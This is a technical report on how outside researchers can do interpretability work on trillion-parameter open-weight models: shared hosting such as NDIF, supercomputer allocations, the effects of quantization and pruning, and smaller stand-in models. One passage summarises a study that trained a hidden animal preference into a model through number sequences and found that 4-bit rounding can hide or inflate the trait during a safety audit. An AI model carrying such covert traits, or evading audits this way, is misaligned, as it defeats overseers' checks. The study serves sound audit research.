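The home page labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 "warm". NDIF does not define these terms there, but the sizes of the models narrow down what "warm" can mean. The next table compares the memory several models need with the memory of the H200 node. The figure for Kimi K2.5 is the total in vLLM's recipe, which includes some working memory in addition to the weights. The other figures cover only the weights.

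| Model | Memory needed | Left on one H200 node |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (16-bit) | 810 GB | 318 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 (8-bit) | 671 GB | 457 GB |
| Both of these | 1,481 GB | 353 GB too little |
| Kimi K2.5 (4-bit) | 640 GB | 488 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (4-bit) | 800 GB | 328 GB |
| Qwen3.8 (4-bit) | 1,200 GB | 72 GB too little |
| Kimi K3 (4-bit experts) | 1,561 GB | 433 GB too little |

Llama 3.1 405B and R1 cannot both fit in the H200 node's memory at their released precision, so "warm" can't mean that both are loaded. NDIF probably keeps their files nearby and loads one model on request, which would mean unloading the other. A researcher who sends a request to R1 just after someone else has used Llama 3.1 405B would probably wait several minutes for the model to load, in addition to waiting in the queue.

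Rounding Llama's weights to 8 bits would reduce the total for both models to 1,076 GB. That would leave 52 GB, or 6.5 GB per GPU, for the key-value cache and everything else, which is very tight for a service with many users. Rounding to 4 bits would leave plenty of room, but users would then be studying a compressed copy of Llama.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama takes 141 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, so it can run on a single A40 node without taking up hardware that the larger models need.

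Kimi K3 does not fit on the H200 node. NDIF's GPUs have 2,280 GB of memory in total, more than K3's weights need. But spreading the model over all of them would be a poor solution, because half the memory is on slower GPUs in six separate nodes and NDIF would have to unload every other model.

However, NDIF would need only one more H200 node to hold K3, and would then have nearly 700 GB to spare. NCSA's *Delta* lists eight nodes of this kind, of which NDIF has one. At the spot rate that Hyperstack paid for its four H100 nodes, keeping K3 loaded for a year would cost about $560,000, or 6% of NDIF's NSF grant. The real cost would be higher because a permanent service can't depend on spot machines, and the grant also has to pay for staff and training.

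Software is probably the harder part. K3 needs five H200 nodes instead of two if the research code has to expand its weights to 16 bits. K2.5 likewise takes up 2 TB at 16 bits and needs two nodes instead of one. Even so, the table shows that NDIF's existing node could hold newer and more capable models than the two largest on its home page, which date from July 2024 and January 2025. Memory is therefore not the only reason those two models are so old.

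### Who can use NDIF

Access to NDIF is free. Researchers create an account, receive a key and put it in their NNsight settings. People who do not write code can run some experiments in a browser with NDIF's Workbench. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the hosted models as open for public use, but *The Fabric* says the NSF-funded computers are for research and education users who have a U.S. affiliation or a U.S. collaborator. These users sign in through CILogin, which lets people log in to other services with their university accounts. *Remote Execution*, a guide for the third-party tool lmprobe, warns that NDIF restricts access to users based in the United States. A European group without an American partner would have to run the software on its own hardware, which is possible because NNsight and NDIF's server code are open source.

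NDIF's introductory pages don't list per-user quotas or typical waiting times. Researchers can check which models are available with a command in NNsight, and anyone planning a study around one of the "warm" models would benefit from trying it at several times of day first. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, users can also have models deployed on demand, including checkpoints saved during training. The models featured on that page in April 2026 ranged from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, released in 2021, to Llama 3.1 405B.

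NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight. This count is weak evidence of research on the largest models, since NNsight also runs on a laptop.

A shared service suits the logit lens, probes and patching, which need short runs and produce small results if the researcher saves selectively. Gradient attribution also works, as NNsight can run a backward pass, though the intermediate values then take up memory that other users could use. Collecting activations for a sparse autoencoder is a poor fit. Goodfire collected about 33 TB from one layer of K2 Thinking, which would take more than six days to download at 60 MB per second. Training the autoencoder on the server would avoid the download, but at Goodfire's speed collection alone would occupy a whole node for 60 hours.

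### A European trial

In 2025 a group led from Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany installed NDIF's software on its own server and invited researchers to use it. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) reports on the trial, which ran from 12 May to 25 June. From 29 applicants, the team chose 16 researchers from seven countries. One criterion was whether the proposed experiments would run on the available hardware, so the team may have turned away the applicants with the most demanding plans.

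The server had eight GPUs with 48 GB each, or 384 GB in total, and mainly hosted three models:

| Model | GPUs | Memory of those GPUs | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 48 GB | 0.25 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 96 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 | 240 GB | 141 GB |

The two larger ones are Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. R1 itself was far too large for the server. The three models took up all eight GPUs, although their weights fill only 157 GB, or 41% of the memory. Some of the rest was necessary working space, but most of the memory on GPT-2's GPU was unusable because models could not share a GPU. The team also had to find out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

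Usage grew from a few requests a day to over 700 on one day in late June. The system mostly kept working, but some models froze, and models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed when the experiment's code tried to access weights the GPUs shared. Downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. A download that long at 60 MB per second would total 108 GB, so the delay could come from a slow connection or from users saving far more than they needed. Users asked for automatic retries, compressed downloads and a way to train sparse autoencoders on the server.

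Researchers in the trial worked mostly with GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, and used a 70-billion-parameter one only occasionally. When asked which models they would like added, several named compact ones such as Gemma 3 and Qwen, while others wanted larger ones. This suggests that hosting a large model does not by itself lead researchers to study it, although the trial was short and people often test new code on a small model before moving to a large one.

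About half of survey respondents estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. These figures fit exactly if only six people responded. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few users gave feedback, and those who did may have been the ones who benefited most from the system.

The team also tried to run the service on a supercomputer at another German university, Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg. There the team had access to eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each, four times as much memory as the Ansbach server, and used a server to test Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Adapting the code to AMD's hardware took only small changes, but the rules of a shared supercomputer caused more trouble. NDIF's software runs in Docker, a system for packaging programs. The centre did not allow Docker because it normally needs administrator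 rights, so the team had to rebuild the main parts for another system. The supercomputer also assigned GPUs only for a fixed time, after which the model would be removed from memory and any service that depended on it would stop working.

### Exclusive time on public clusters

Academic researchers can also apply for time on a public supercomputer and run the model themselves. In the United States, they can apply through ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on university machines, or through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides computing for AI research. In Britain, the largest public machine for AI is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, where the vLLM-Lens plugin was tested. A successful applicant receives a budget of GPU-hours and submits jobs to a queue. Once a job starts, the researcher has exclusive use of its nodes until it ends.

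NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 152 nodes with four GH200s each. NSF and NAIRR projects share 132 of the nodes, and the University of Illinois has the other 20. Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with 5,448 GH200s, also in nodes of four.

| Machine | Nodes | GPU memory per node | Nodes needed for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, H200 nodes | 8 | 1,128 GB | 2 |
| DeltaAI | 152 | 384 GB | 8 |
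| Isambard-AI | 1,362 | 384 GB | 8 |

All three have enough hardware for K3. The model would use about 5% of the nodes on DeltaAI and well under 1% on Isambard-AI. But Delta might be unable to run it, because NCSA's *Running Jobs* appears to allow only one H200 node per job. One node is enough for K2.5 or R1, so a researcher with time on Delta could run a trillion-parameter model without sharing it with other users. Delta has many more A100 and A40 nodes, but each has only 160 to 320 GB of GPU memory.

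Jobs on DeltaAI can run for at most 48 hours. ACCESS reported in late October 2026 that jobs in the main queue had waited an average of 2.6 hours over the previous 30 days, ranging from zero to 34.9 hours. For Delta, which has the same time limit, ACCESS gives an average wait of 1.4 hours and a maximum of 18.7 hours for the nodes with eight A100s. These averages cover jobs of every size. A job that needs eight nodes at once will probably wait longer than most, because all eight must be free before it can start.

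A few hours in a queue matter much more when a researcher is still fixing the code than when the experiment is finished, because every failed attempt may mean another wait. DeltaAI has a separate interactive queue for testing, which charges a higher rate and allows at most four nodes per job and eight node-hours of running jobs per user. The vLLM-Lens benchmark used four nodes for K2.5, so a researcher could test code on that model for up to two hours at a time. K3 needs eight nodes, so researchers studying it on DeltaAI have to use the main queue to find bugs that appear only at full size.

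The offloading methods allow some of this testing on a single node. A DeltaAI node has 384 GB of GPU memory, 480 GB of ordinary memory and a 3.5 TB disk, so it can store all of K3. If the software fills both kinds of memory and reads the remaining 700 GB from the disk at 7 GB per second, one pass through the model takes about 100 seconds. That is fast enough to check a hook but too slow to generate long answers.

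ACCESS charges for the GPUs a job reserves, even when they are idle. Keeping K3 loaded on eight DeltaAI nodes for 48 hours therefore takes at least 1,536 GPU-hours from a project's budget, however many prompts the researcher runs. A smaller problem is that DeltaAI has ARM processors, so researchers must rebuild programs compiled for Delta's x86 processors before running them there.

These rules suit a simulation that runs for a day and saves its results, but a service like NDIF has to be available whenever a request arrives. Suppose a group tried to run such a service for K3 through DeltaAI's ordinary queue. Reloading the model every two days would not be a serious problem, because it took 11 minutes on Hyperstack's cluster once the files were in place. But if the group requested new nodes only when the old job ended, the service would be down for at least 2.6 hours each time on average,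 and occasionally for more than a day. If it requested them earlier, it might be charged for 16 nodes while the two jobs overlapped. Running a single copy for a year would use about 280,000 GPU-hours. A permanent service needs nodes reserved by the computing centre, as NDIF has on Delta, and other projects can't use those nodes even when nobody is sending requests.

### Public services that return only text

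Some public institutions already host open-weight models for researchers to share, but in a form that is of little use for interpretability. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), part of a U.S. national laboratory, runs one such service. ALCF's *Inference Endpoints* describes a web page where users with an Argonne account can choose a model and chat with it. "Live" models are ready at once, while "offline" models have to wait for a free node and then load, so the service handles the shortage of GPU memory much as NDIF seems to. Users receive text but not activations, so an interpretability researcher could use the service only to produce transcripts for analysis elsewhere.

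A text service may not need a system as general as NDIF to support interpretability research. vLLM-Lens accepts a list of layers to save or a vector to add, so users do not need to send any code. An institution that already runs vLLM could offer those two functions with less risk than letting strangers run Python on its servers. It would have to limit how much data each user can save. Researchers who wanted to change a single expert or run a backward pass would still need NDIF or their own nodes.

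## Quantization: studying a compressed copy

A researcher who cannot get more GPU memory can shrink the model instead. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which reduces the memory for the weights almost in proportion. Llama 3.1 405B needs eleven H100s for its weights alone at 16 bits, but only three at 4 bits. This helps interpretability research only if findings from the compressed copy also hold for the original.

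### Rounding eight weights

The simplest method divides a group of weights by a shared number, called the scale, and rounds each result to the nearest integer. Four bits can store 16 integers, and this example uses the 15 from −7 to 7. The largest of its eight weights is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.34 | 0.07 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
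| Divided by the scale | 1.2 | −3.4 | 0.7 | 7.0 | −2.1 | 0.2 | −4.8 | 3.1 |
| Stored integer | 1 | −3 | 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 | −5 | 3 |
| Recovered weight | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Error | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

To recover a weight, the software multiplies the integer by the scale. The average error here is 0.019, about 7% of the average size of a weight, and no error can exceed half the scale.

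One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the fourth weight were 2.80, the scale would have to be 0.40. Three of the other weights would become zero, and the average error would be four times as large. With small groups, the coarser rounding affects fewer weights, but each group needs its own scale. An 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, as in Kimi K3's MXFP4 format, adds about 0.09 TB for 2.8 trillion weights.

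NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses groups of 16, so it takes 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4, according to *QATFactory* (2026), a paper on software for training quantized models. Both formats use very short floating-point numbers instead of integers. These numbers are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

Developers can also round other parts of the computation. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) distinguishes methods that round only the weights, both weights and activations, or the key-value cache. Rounding activations speeds up the arithmetic, but it also alters some of the numbers that interpretability researchers want to record. Rounding activations to 4 bits is difficult because a few are far larger than the rest and, like the weight of 2.80, make the rounding coarser for their group. Rounding the key-value cache saves memory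 on long texts and slightly changes the information that later tokens receive from earlier ones.

### When the compressed version is the original

Some developers round a model's weights before releasing it. The news article *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 with 4-bit integers. NVIDIA's model card for K3 describes quantization-aware training from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. In quantization-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, so it learns weights that work well after rounding.

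A researcher who studies the 4-bit K3 is therefore studying the model that people use. Expanding its experts to 16 bits for research code does not change the weights' values. The activations may still differ slightly, because research code often keeps them at 16 bits where a fast inference engine rounds them to 8.

This also means that the largest recent models already have most of the memory savings quantization can provide. A group without enough memory for K3 would have to quantize it below 4 bits. Quantization saves the most memory on models released at 16 or 8 bits, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1.

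Third parties have published versions of K3 that differ from the original to varying degrees. NVIDIA (2026) released an NVFP4 version on 14 August, less than three weeks after Moonshot released the weights. NVFP4 uses the same 4-bit values as MXFP4 but in smaller groups, so converting from MXFP4 could in principle preserve nearly every weight. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* also compresses attention and the shared experts, which Moonshot had kept at higher precision. VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* uses groups of 128 weights, and *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* mostly uses groups of 512. Researchers who publish results on "Kimi K3" need to name the exact file they used.

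### What survives 8-bit and 4-bit rounding

Even with the same weights, a model's activations vary slightly from one setup to another. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, changing only the number of texts in a batch typically shifted the activations by about 1%. Across all the batch sizes and number formats tested, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed.

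During generation, these tiny differences sometimes changed the model's next word, after which the two runs processed different text. In those cases, 12.9% of verdicts changed. A fair test of quantization has to give both copies the same text and should count only differences larger than this background variation.

Steering vectors change little in direction when a model is quantized. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at 16 bits, at 8 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format designed for normally distributed weights. The study computed each steering vector separately at each precision and compared directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical. Compared with the 16-bit vectors, the 8-bit vectors scored 0.989 to 0.998 and the NF4 vectors 0.945 to 0.990. These vectors are differences of averages, like Marks and Tegmark's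 simplest truth probe, so the result suggests that quantization would change such probes little too. Khatri's study cannot confirm this because it did not quantize the weights.

However, a quantized model can perform differently from the original even when their vectors are similar. NF4 quantization lowered the score of Mistral-7B, one of the four models, from 54.5% to 36.5% on a set of maths problems before Bhandari and Wade applied any steering.

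A researcher may also want to compute a vector on the original and use it on the copy. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested this on two models with about 2 billion parameters, using steering that reduces toxic language by pushing different tokens in different directions. On the NF4 copies, steering computed on the full-precision original never left significantly more toxicity than steering fitted to the copy. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) looked for the direction that makes two Llama models refuse harmful requests. After quantization, the best direction was still at the same layer and token position. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, moved it in four of five cases.

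Individual SAE features are more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied an SAE trained on the original Gemma-2-2B to activations from that model and from rounded copies of it, on the same 500,000 tokens. In the table, a feature counts as surviving if its values in the original and the rounded copy had a correlation above 0.9, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

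| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features surviving | Features in between | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

The table's 4-bit row probably overstates the damage a good 4-bit format would do. Duan used plain rounding with one scale for each row of a weight matrix, so each scale covered thousands of weights instead of 32. This crude rounding may explain part of the contrast with steering vectors. Averaging probably contributes too, because a steering vector combines many examples and much of the rounding noise cancels out, while a feature's value on a single token contains all of it.

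Strong features survived far better than weak ones. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. A researcher who uses an existing SAE on a compressed model can therefore put more trust in features that activate strongly than in those that activate weakly.

The logit lens and activation patching still give similar results on a 4-bit model to those on the original. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao et al., 2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts after rounding with GPTQ, a widely used method that chooses the rounding to keep each layer's output close to the original. When the 4-bit model still answered correctly, the logit lens showed the answer emerging across the layers much as in the original. The answer still appeared in the middle and later layers where the model had begun to fail, but more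 weakly. Patching in the original's activation at the last token of the subject largely repaired these failures. Setting activations to zero one place at a time showed that the same places mattered in both models.

The evidence on attributions is thinner. Singh and Sajjad used a gradient-based method to count the neurons in three layers that contribute most to a model's answers. In Mistral-7B the count fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits. In Llama-2-7B it barely changed between 16 bits (1,280) and 8 bits (1,279), although the first layer's count fell from 66 to 52. The counts also don't show whether the neurons are the same at each precision. In image classifiers, *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) found that quantization could substantially change the heatmaps used to explain a decision while accuracy stayed much the same.

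For most purposes, an 8-bit copy of a small dense model is a good substitute for the original. A good 4-bit copy is adequate for finding average directions and locating where a computation happens, but riskier for claims about one faint feature or a ranking of individual neurons.

### Why similar scores can hide different internals

A benchmark records only a model's final answers, so it can miss damage to one part of the model when another part compensates. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured this compensation with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A few attention heads are mostly responsible for retrieving the name.

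Rounding ten of these heads to 4 bits with deliberately poor settings in Pythia-410M, a small research model, cut their direct contribution to Mary's lead over John by 1.70 in the model's scores. The lead itself fell by only 0.54, because other heads that normally suppress the answer suppressed it less and the remaining components also adjusted. A test of the output alone would therefore miss about two thirds of the damage.

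Larger models compensated less. When Gupta and colleagues switched off enough heads to remove 0.5 from the lead, the 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while a 12-billion-parameter model made up only about a quarter of it. They report the same trend for compressed heads. A format that is harmless in a small model may therefore not be harmless in a very large one.

Quantization can also improve a model's score while changing its features. In Duan's experiment, 7-bit rounding lowered perplexity but noticeably changed nearly a fifth of the features. The lower perplexity may be a quirk of the test, since the original model's perplexity was unusually high for its size.

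A benchmark can also miss changes in behaviour it does not test, including hidden traits that researchers are looking for. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden liking for pandas by training it on number sequences written by a copy that had been told to prefer pandas. Asked for its favourite animal, the trained model answered "panda" with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for control models trained on neutral sequences. They then rounded the model to 4 bits with two methods whose errors were almost equal in size. The probability rose to about 64% with HQQ and fell to about 29% with NF4.

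Both copies kept over 99% of the change that training had made to the weights, so comparing the weights alone would not have revealed the difference in behaviour. Shuffling HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, without changing their sizes, left the preference at anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. Models trained on text that openly praised pandas hardly changed under either method. Rounding therefore seems most likely to disturb the kind of subtle, hidden trait that a safety audit tries to find. An auditor who studies a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model could miss such a trait or overestimate it.

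### A test on a large model

The largest model these experiments quantized in full is Gemma-2-9B, with 9.2 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many. The models compared are also dense, so the results do not show how rounding affects routing. When two experts have nearly equal router scores, a small rounding error can send a token to a different expert, which changes that layer's output and the input to later routers.

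Outsiders cannot compare K3 with a 16-bit version because Moonshot released the experts only at 4 bits. DeepSeek R1 would be a better model for testing the effects of quantization, because Goodfire's two SAEs are available for it and a single H200 node could load the 8-bit original and then a 4-bit copy.

The researcher would run the same text through both copies and compare the residual stream at each layer, the SAE feature activations, the outputs of a few probes, and the share of tokens that each router sends to the same experts. The researcher should also test steering vectors computed on one copy on the other. Using two 4-bit methods would show whether the choice of method matters as much as it did for the pandas, and rerunning the original with another batch size would measure the background variation. A similar test could compare 16-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1 405B, though without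 the routing comparison.

Apart from the steering, most of this work needs little computing time. Duan's 500,000 tokens would take about 36 seconds at the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reached with K2 Thinking. Most of the effort would go into loading the models and checking the hooks.

### Gradients and retraining

A small change in the input to a rounding function usually leaves the output unchanged. The function's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to predict how a larger change would affect the result.

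Gradient attribution still works if only the weights are rounded, because it calculates how the output depends on the activations, and the recovered weights are constants in that calculation. However, fast software routines for 4-bit weights often support only the forward pass, so the program may have to expand the weights to 16 bits, one layer at a time or all at once.

When the model also rounds its activations, as K3 does, the rounding puts a step function between the activation and the output. The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator. As *AllotNet* (2026) describes it, the forward pass uses the rounded numbers, while the backward pass treats the rounding step as if it had copied its input unchanged. This gives a usable gradient, but for a slightly different computation from the one the model performed. This error adds to the one that gradient attribution already makes by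 treating the model as linear.

Rounding also interferes with retraining. In the example with eight weights, the stored values are 0.10 apart, so an update of 0.001 would never change the integer. Training software therefore keeps a higher-precision copy of every weight, adds the small updates there and rounds again for each forward pass. Because of this copy, K3's 4-bit release does not reduce the 34 TB needed to retrain the whole model. Large activations make training at 4 bits even harder. *ReQAT* (2026) found this problem especially severe in the last matrix of each MLP, and leaving that matrix unrounded substantially reduced the training loss. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of these difficulties because it keeps the 4-bit weights fixed.

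### Below 4 bits

Versions of K3 with 1 to 3 bits per weight could fit on a single older machine:

| Average bits per weight | Size of the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (as released) | 1,561 GB | Two nodes of eight H200s |
| 2.5 | 875 GB | One node of eight H200s |
| 1.5 | 525 GB | One node of eight H100s |
| 1 | 350 GB | One node of four GH200s |

In the small models that researchers have tested, this much rounding does a different kind of damage. HQQ at 3 bits noticeably degraded the answers of Masud and Shefa's original Qwen model, and at 2 bits the model no longer produced real words. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with 2-bit GPTQ, accuracy on factual questions fell to zero, and the logit lens showed no sign of the right answer at any layer. The most active neurons were mostly different from those in the unquantized model. Patching in the correct activation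 at the subject no longer helped, because the later layers could not use it. A researcher could not rely on such a copy to learn how the unquantized model recalls facts.

The 2.5-bit copy of K3 may do better. Its publishers use a newer method that adapts the available values to each group of weights, and they present the copy as a first showcase of that method. Before relying on such a copy, a researcher can use offloading to run the released K3 once over a batch of short texts, then compare its activations and expert routing with the copy's on the same texts. If they are close, the researcher can reasonably look for effects in the faster copy and confirm the most important ones on the original.

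### Removing experts

Another way to shrink a mixture of experts is to delete some of the experts, usually those the model uses least on a sample of text. The routers then choose from the ones that remain. Deleting half of K3's routed experts would leave about 830 GB at the released precision, which fits on one H200 node. The remaining weights are unchanged, but many tokens lose experts they would have been routed to. If the deleted half were random and routing were even, a token would lose an average of eight of its 16 experts in each layer. Deleting rarely used experts does less harm on text that resembles the sample, but it could badly affect a language or subject that the sample left out.

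Studies of ordinary pruning are somewhat encouraging. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 1B after removing half of the weights with Wanda, which spares weights that multiply large activations. The share of activation variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7%. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that SAEs trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B worked almost as well on pruned versions as SAEs trained on those versions.

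Those methods, however, remove weights throughout the model, while deleting experts removes whole sub-networks. Many of the SAE features that Zhuo and colleagues studied, such as the one for Java, drew heavily on one expert. Deleting that expert could weaken the model's features for Java while hardly affecting the rest. So a researcher who fails to find a feature in the reduced model cannot conclude that the full model lacks it.

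## Distilled and smaller models as stand-ins

Herbst and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones to see which are easier to interpret. They tested 12 models but lacked the GPU memory and compute to test the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3. The researchers expect their findings to hold for those models too, because they route tokens about as sparsely as the ones tested. Similarly, many outside researchers who cannot load a large model even in compressed form find a mechanism in a smaller model and assume that the large one has it too.

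How safe that assumption is depends on what the two models have in common.

| Stand-in | Model it stands for | What they share | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distilled student, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Its teacher, DeepSeek R1 | Much of what they write | Similar internal steps produce the text |
| A small member of a family, such as Llama 3.1 8B | The largest member, Llama 3.1 405B | Design, tokenizer and training data | Training produces the same mechanism at both sizes |
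| A small mixture of experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B | A giant one, such as Kimi K3 | Routers and experts | Experts divide the work in the same way, however many there are |

### What a distilled student copies

In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. DeepSeek did something simpler in January 2025. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained six existing open-weight models to reproduce them: four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. For each example, training of this kind minimizes

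$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. R1's activations do not appear in this formula. If two internal methods give the answer the same probability, they have the same loss, and training has no reason to prefer the one R1 uses.

Suppose the teacher multiplies 19 by 21 by computing 19 × 20 and adding 19, while the student squares 20 and subtracts 1. Both answer 399, and the two methods agree on every product of this kind. A probe that looks for the intermediate value 380 would work on the teacher and fail on the student. R1 writes out much of its reasoning, which constrains the student more than an answer alone would, because the student has to reproduce the written steps too. But the two models can still compute what to write next in different ways.

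The students also keep the design of the models they started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has Llama's 80 dense layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. R1 has a width of 7,168 and 61 layers, most of which have 256 routed experts each. A steering vector from the student is therefore the wrong length for R1, the two models' layers don't clearly correspond, and the student has no routing to study. A finding about how the student backtracks in its reasoning describes Llama after training on R1's text, and may or may not apply to R1.

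Training on a model's outputs can transfer traits that a reader would not notice in the text. Masud and Shefa's Qwen model acquired a preference for pandas from number sequences, but a copy of the same model had generated them. R1 and Llama have no such common origin, so there is less reason to expect R1's hidden traits to appear in Llama models trained on its outputs.

A researcher can measure how similar R1 and a student are inside. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works even when the two models have different widths:

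$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

$X$ holds one model's activation vector for each text and $Y$ holds the other's, both with the average vector subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two models arrange the texts in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The number of texts, say 50,000, should be well above the width of the activation vectors, because with fewer texts even unrelated models score high. At 200 tokens each, 50,000 texts contain 10 million tokens, which would take about 12 minutes to process at the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking.

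The comparison also needs the original Llama model that the student started from. If the student resembles R1 no more than the original Llama does, distillation has not brought their internals closer. A high similarity score would only show that the two models separate texts in similar ways, so a causal test is worth adding. A researcher could check whether steering works in the students only after an opening phrase, as Goodfire found with R1. If so, the students would be more credible substitutes for R1 in steering experiments.

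### One family at several sizes

A small member of the same family is a better-controlled stand-in, since it usually has the same basic design and much the same training data. Even so, some findings may not carry over to the larger model. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes worked well in both sizes of Llama 2, but true and false number comparisons had a different geometry in each.

Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from smaller models when a quantity changes smoothly with size. If the error rate of Wu and Wei's truth probes kept falling by 14% with each doubling in size, it would drop from 5.6% in the largest Qwen2.5 model to about 2.5% at Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters. But K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, and extending the trend to that size gives 5.2%. All seven Qwen2.5 models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, so researchers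 can't tell from them which count to use. K3 also comes from a different developer and was trained on different data, so the trend may not hold for it. Researchers could find K3's actual error rate with one pass of the labelled statements through the model.

Effect sizes measured in small models can mislead more badly. Gupta and colleagues switched off some attention heads in a small and a large Pythia model and found that the small one compensated much more fully. A researcher who judged by the small model's answers would conclude that these heads hardly matter, though the same kind of test in the large model would show that they do.

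A smaller model from the same family is a reasonable guide to whether the larger model represents something and how to look for it, but a worse guide to the geometry of that representation or how much the larger model's answer depends on one component.

### From 128 experts to 896

Herbst and colleagues published the broadest comparison for mixtures of experts in April 2026. They tested whether single neurons inside an expert represent single concepts. For each of 58 concepts, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a probe on only those neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough, the concept has a neuron more or less to itself, but if the probe needs dozens, the model has spread the concept over many neurons that also do other things.

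Probes on experts often scored close to their best with just one neuron, while probes on dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, clearly beat the dense OLMo-7B from the same family, so having more weights does not explain the result. Probe scores were also higher in models with sparser routing, where the router picks a smaller share of the experts for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which had the least sparse routing, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had the sparsest.

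The next table extends the comparison to the giant models. It leaves out shared experts.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 21 billion | 64 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
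| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |

The share of experts used for each token falls by a factor of 4 from Mixtral to Qwen3-30B-A3B, and by another factor of 3.5 from there to K3. Extending the trend to K3 nearly doubles its range on a log scale. Even DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1, uses only half the share used by the sparsest model that Herbst and colleagues tested.

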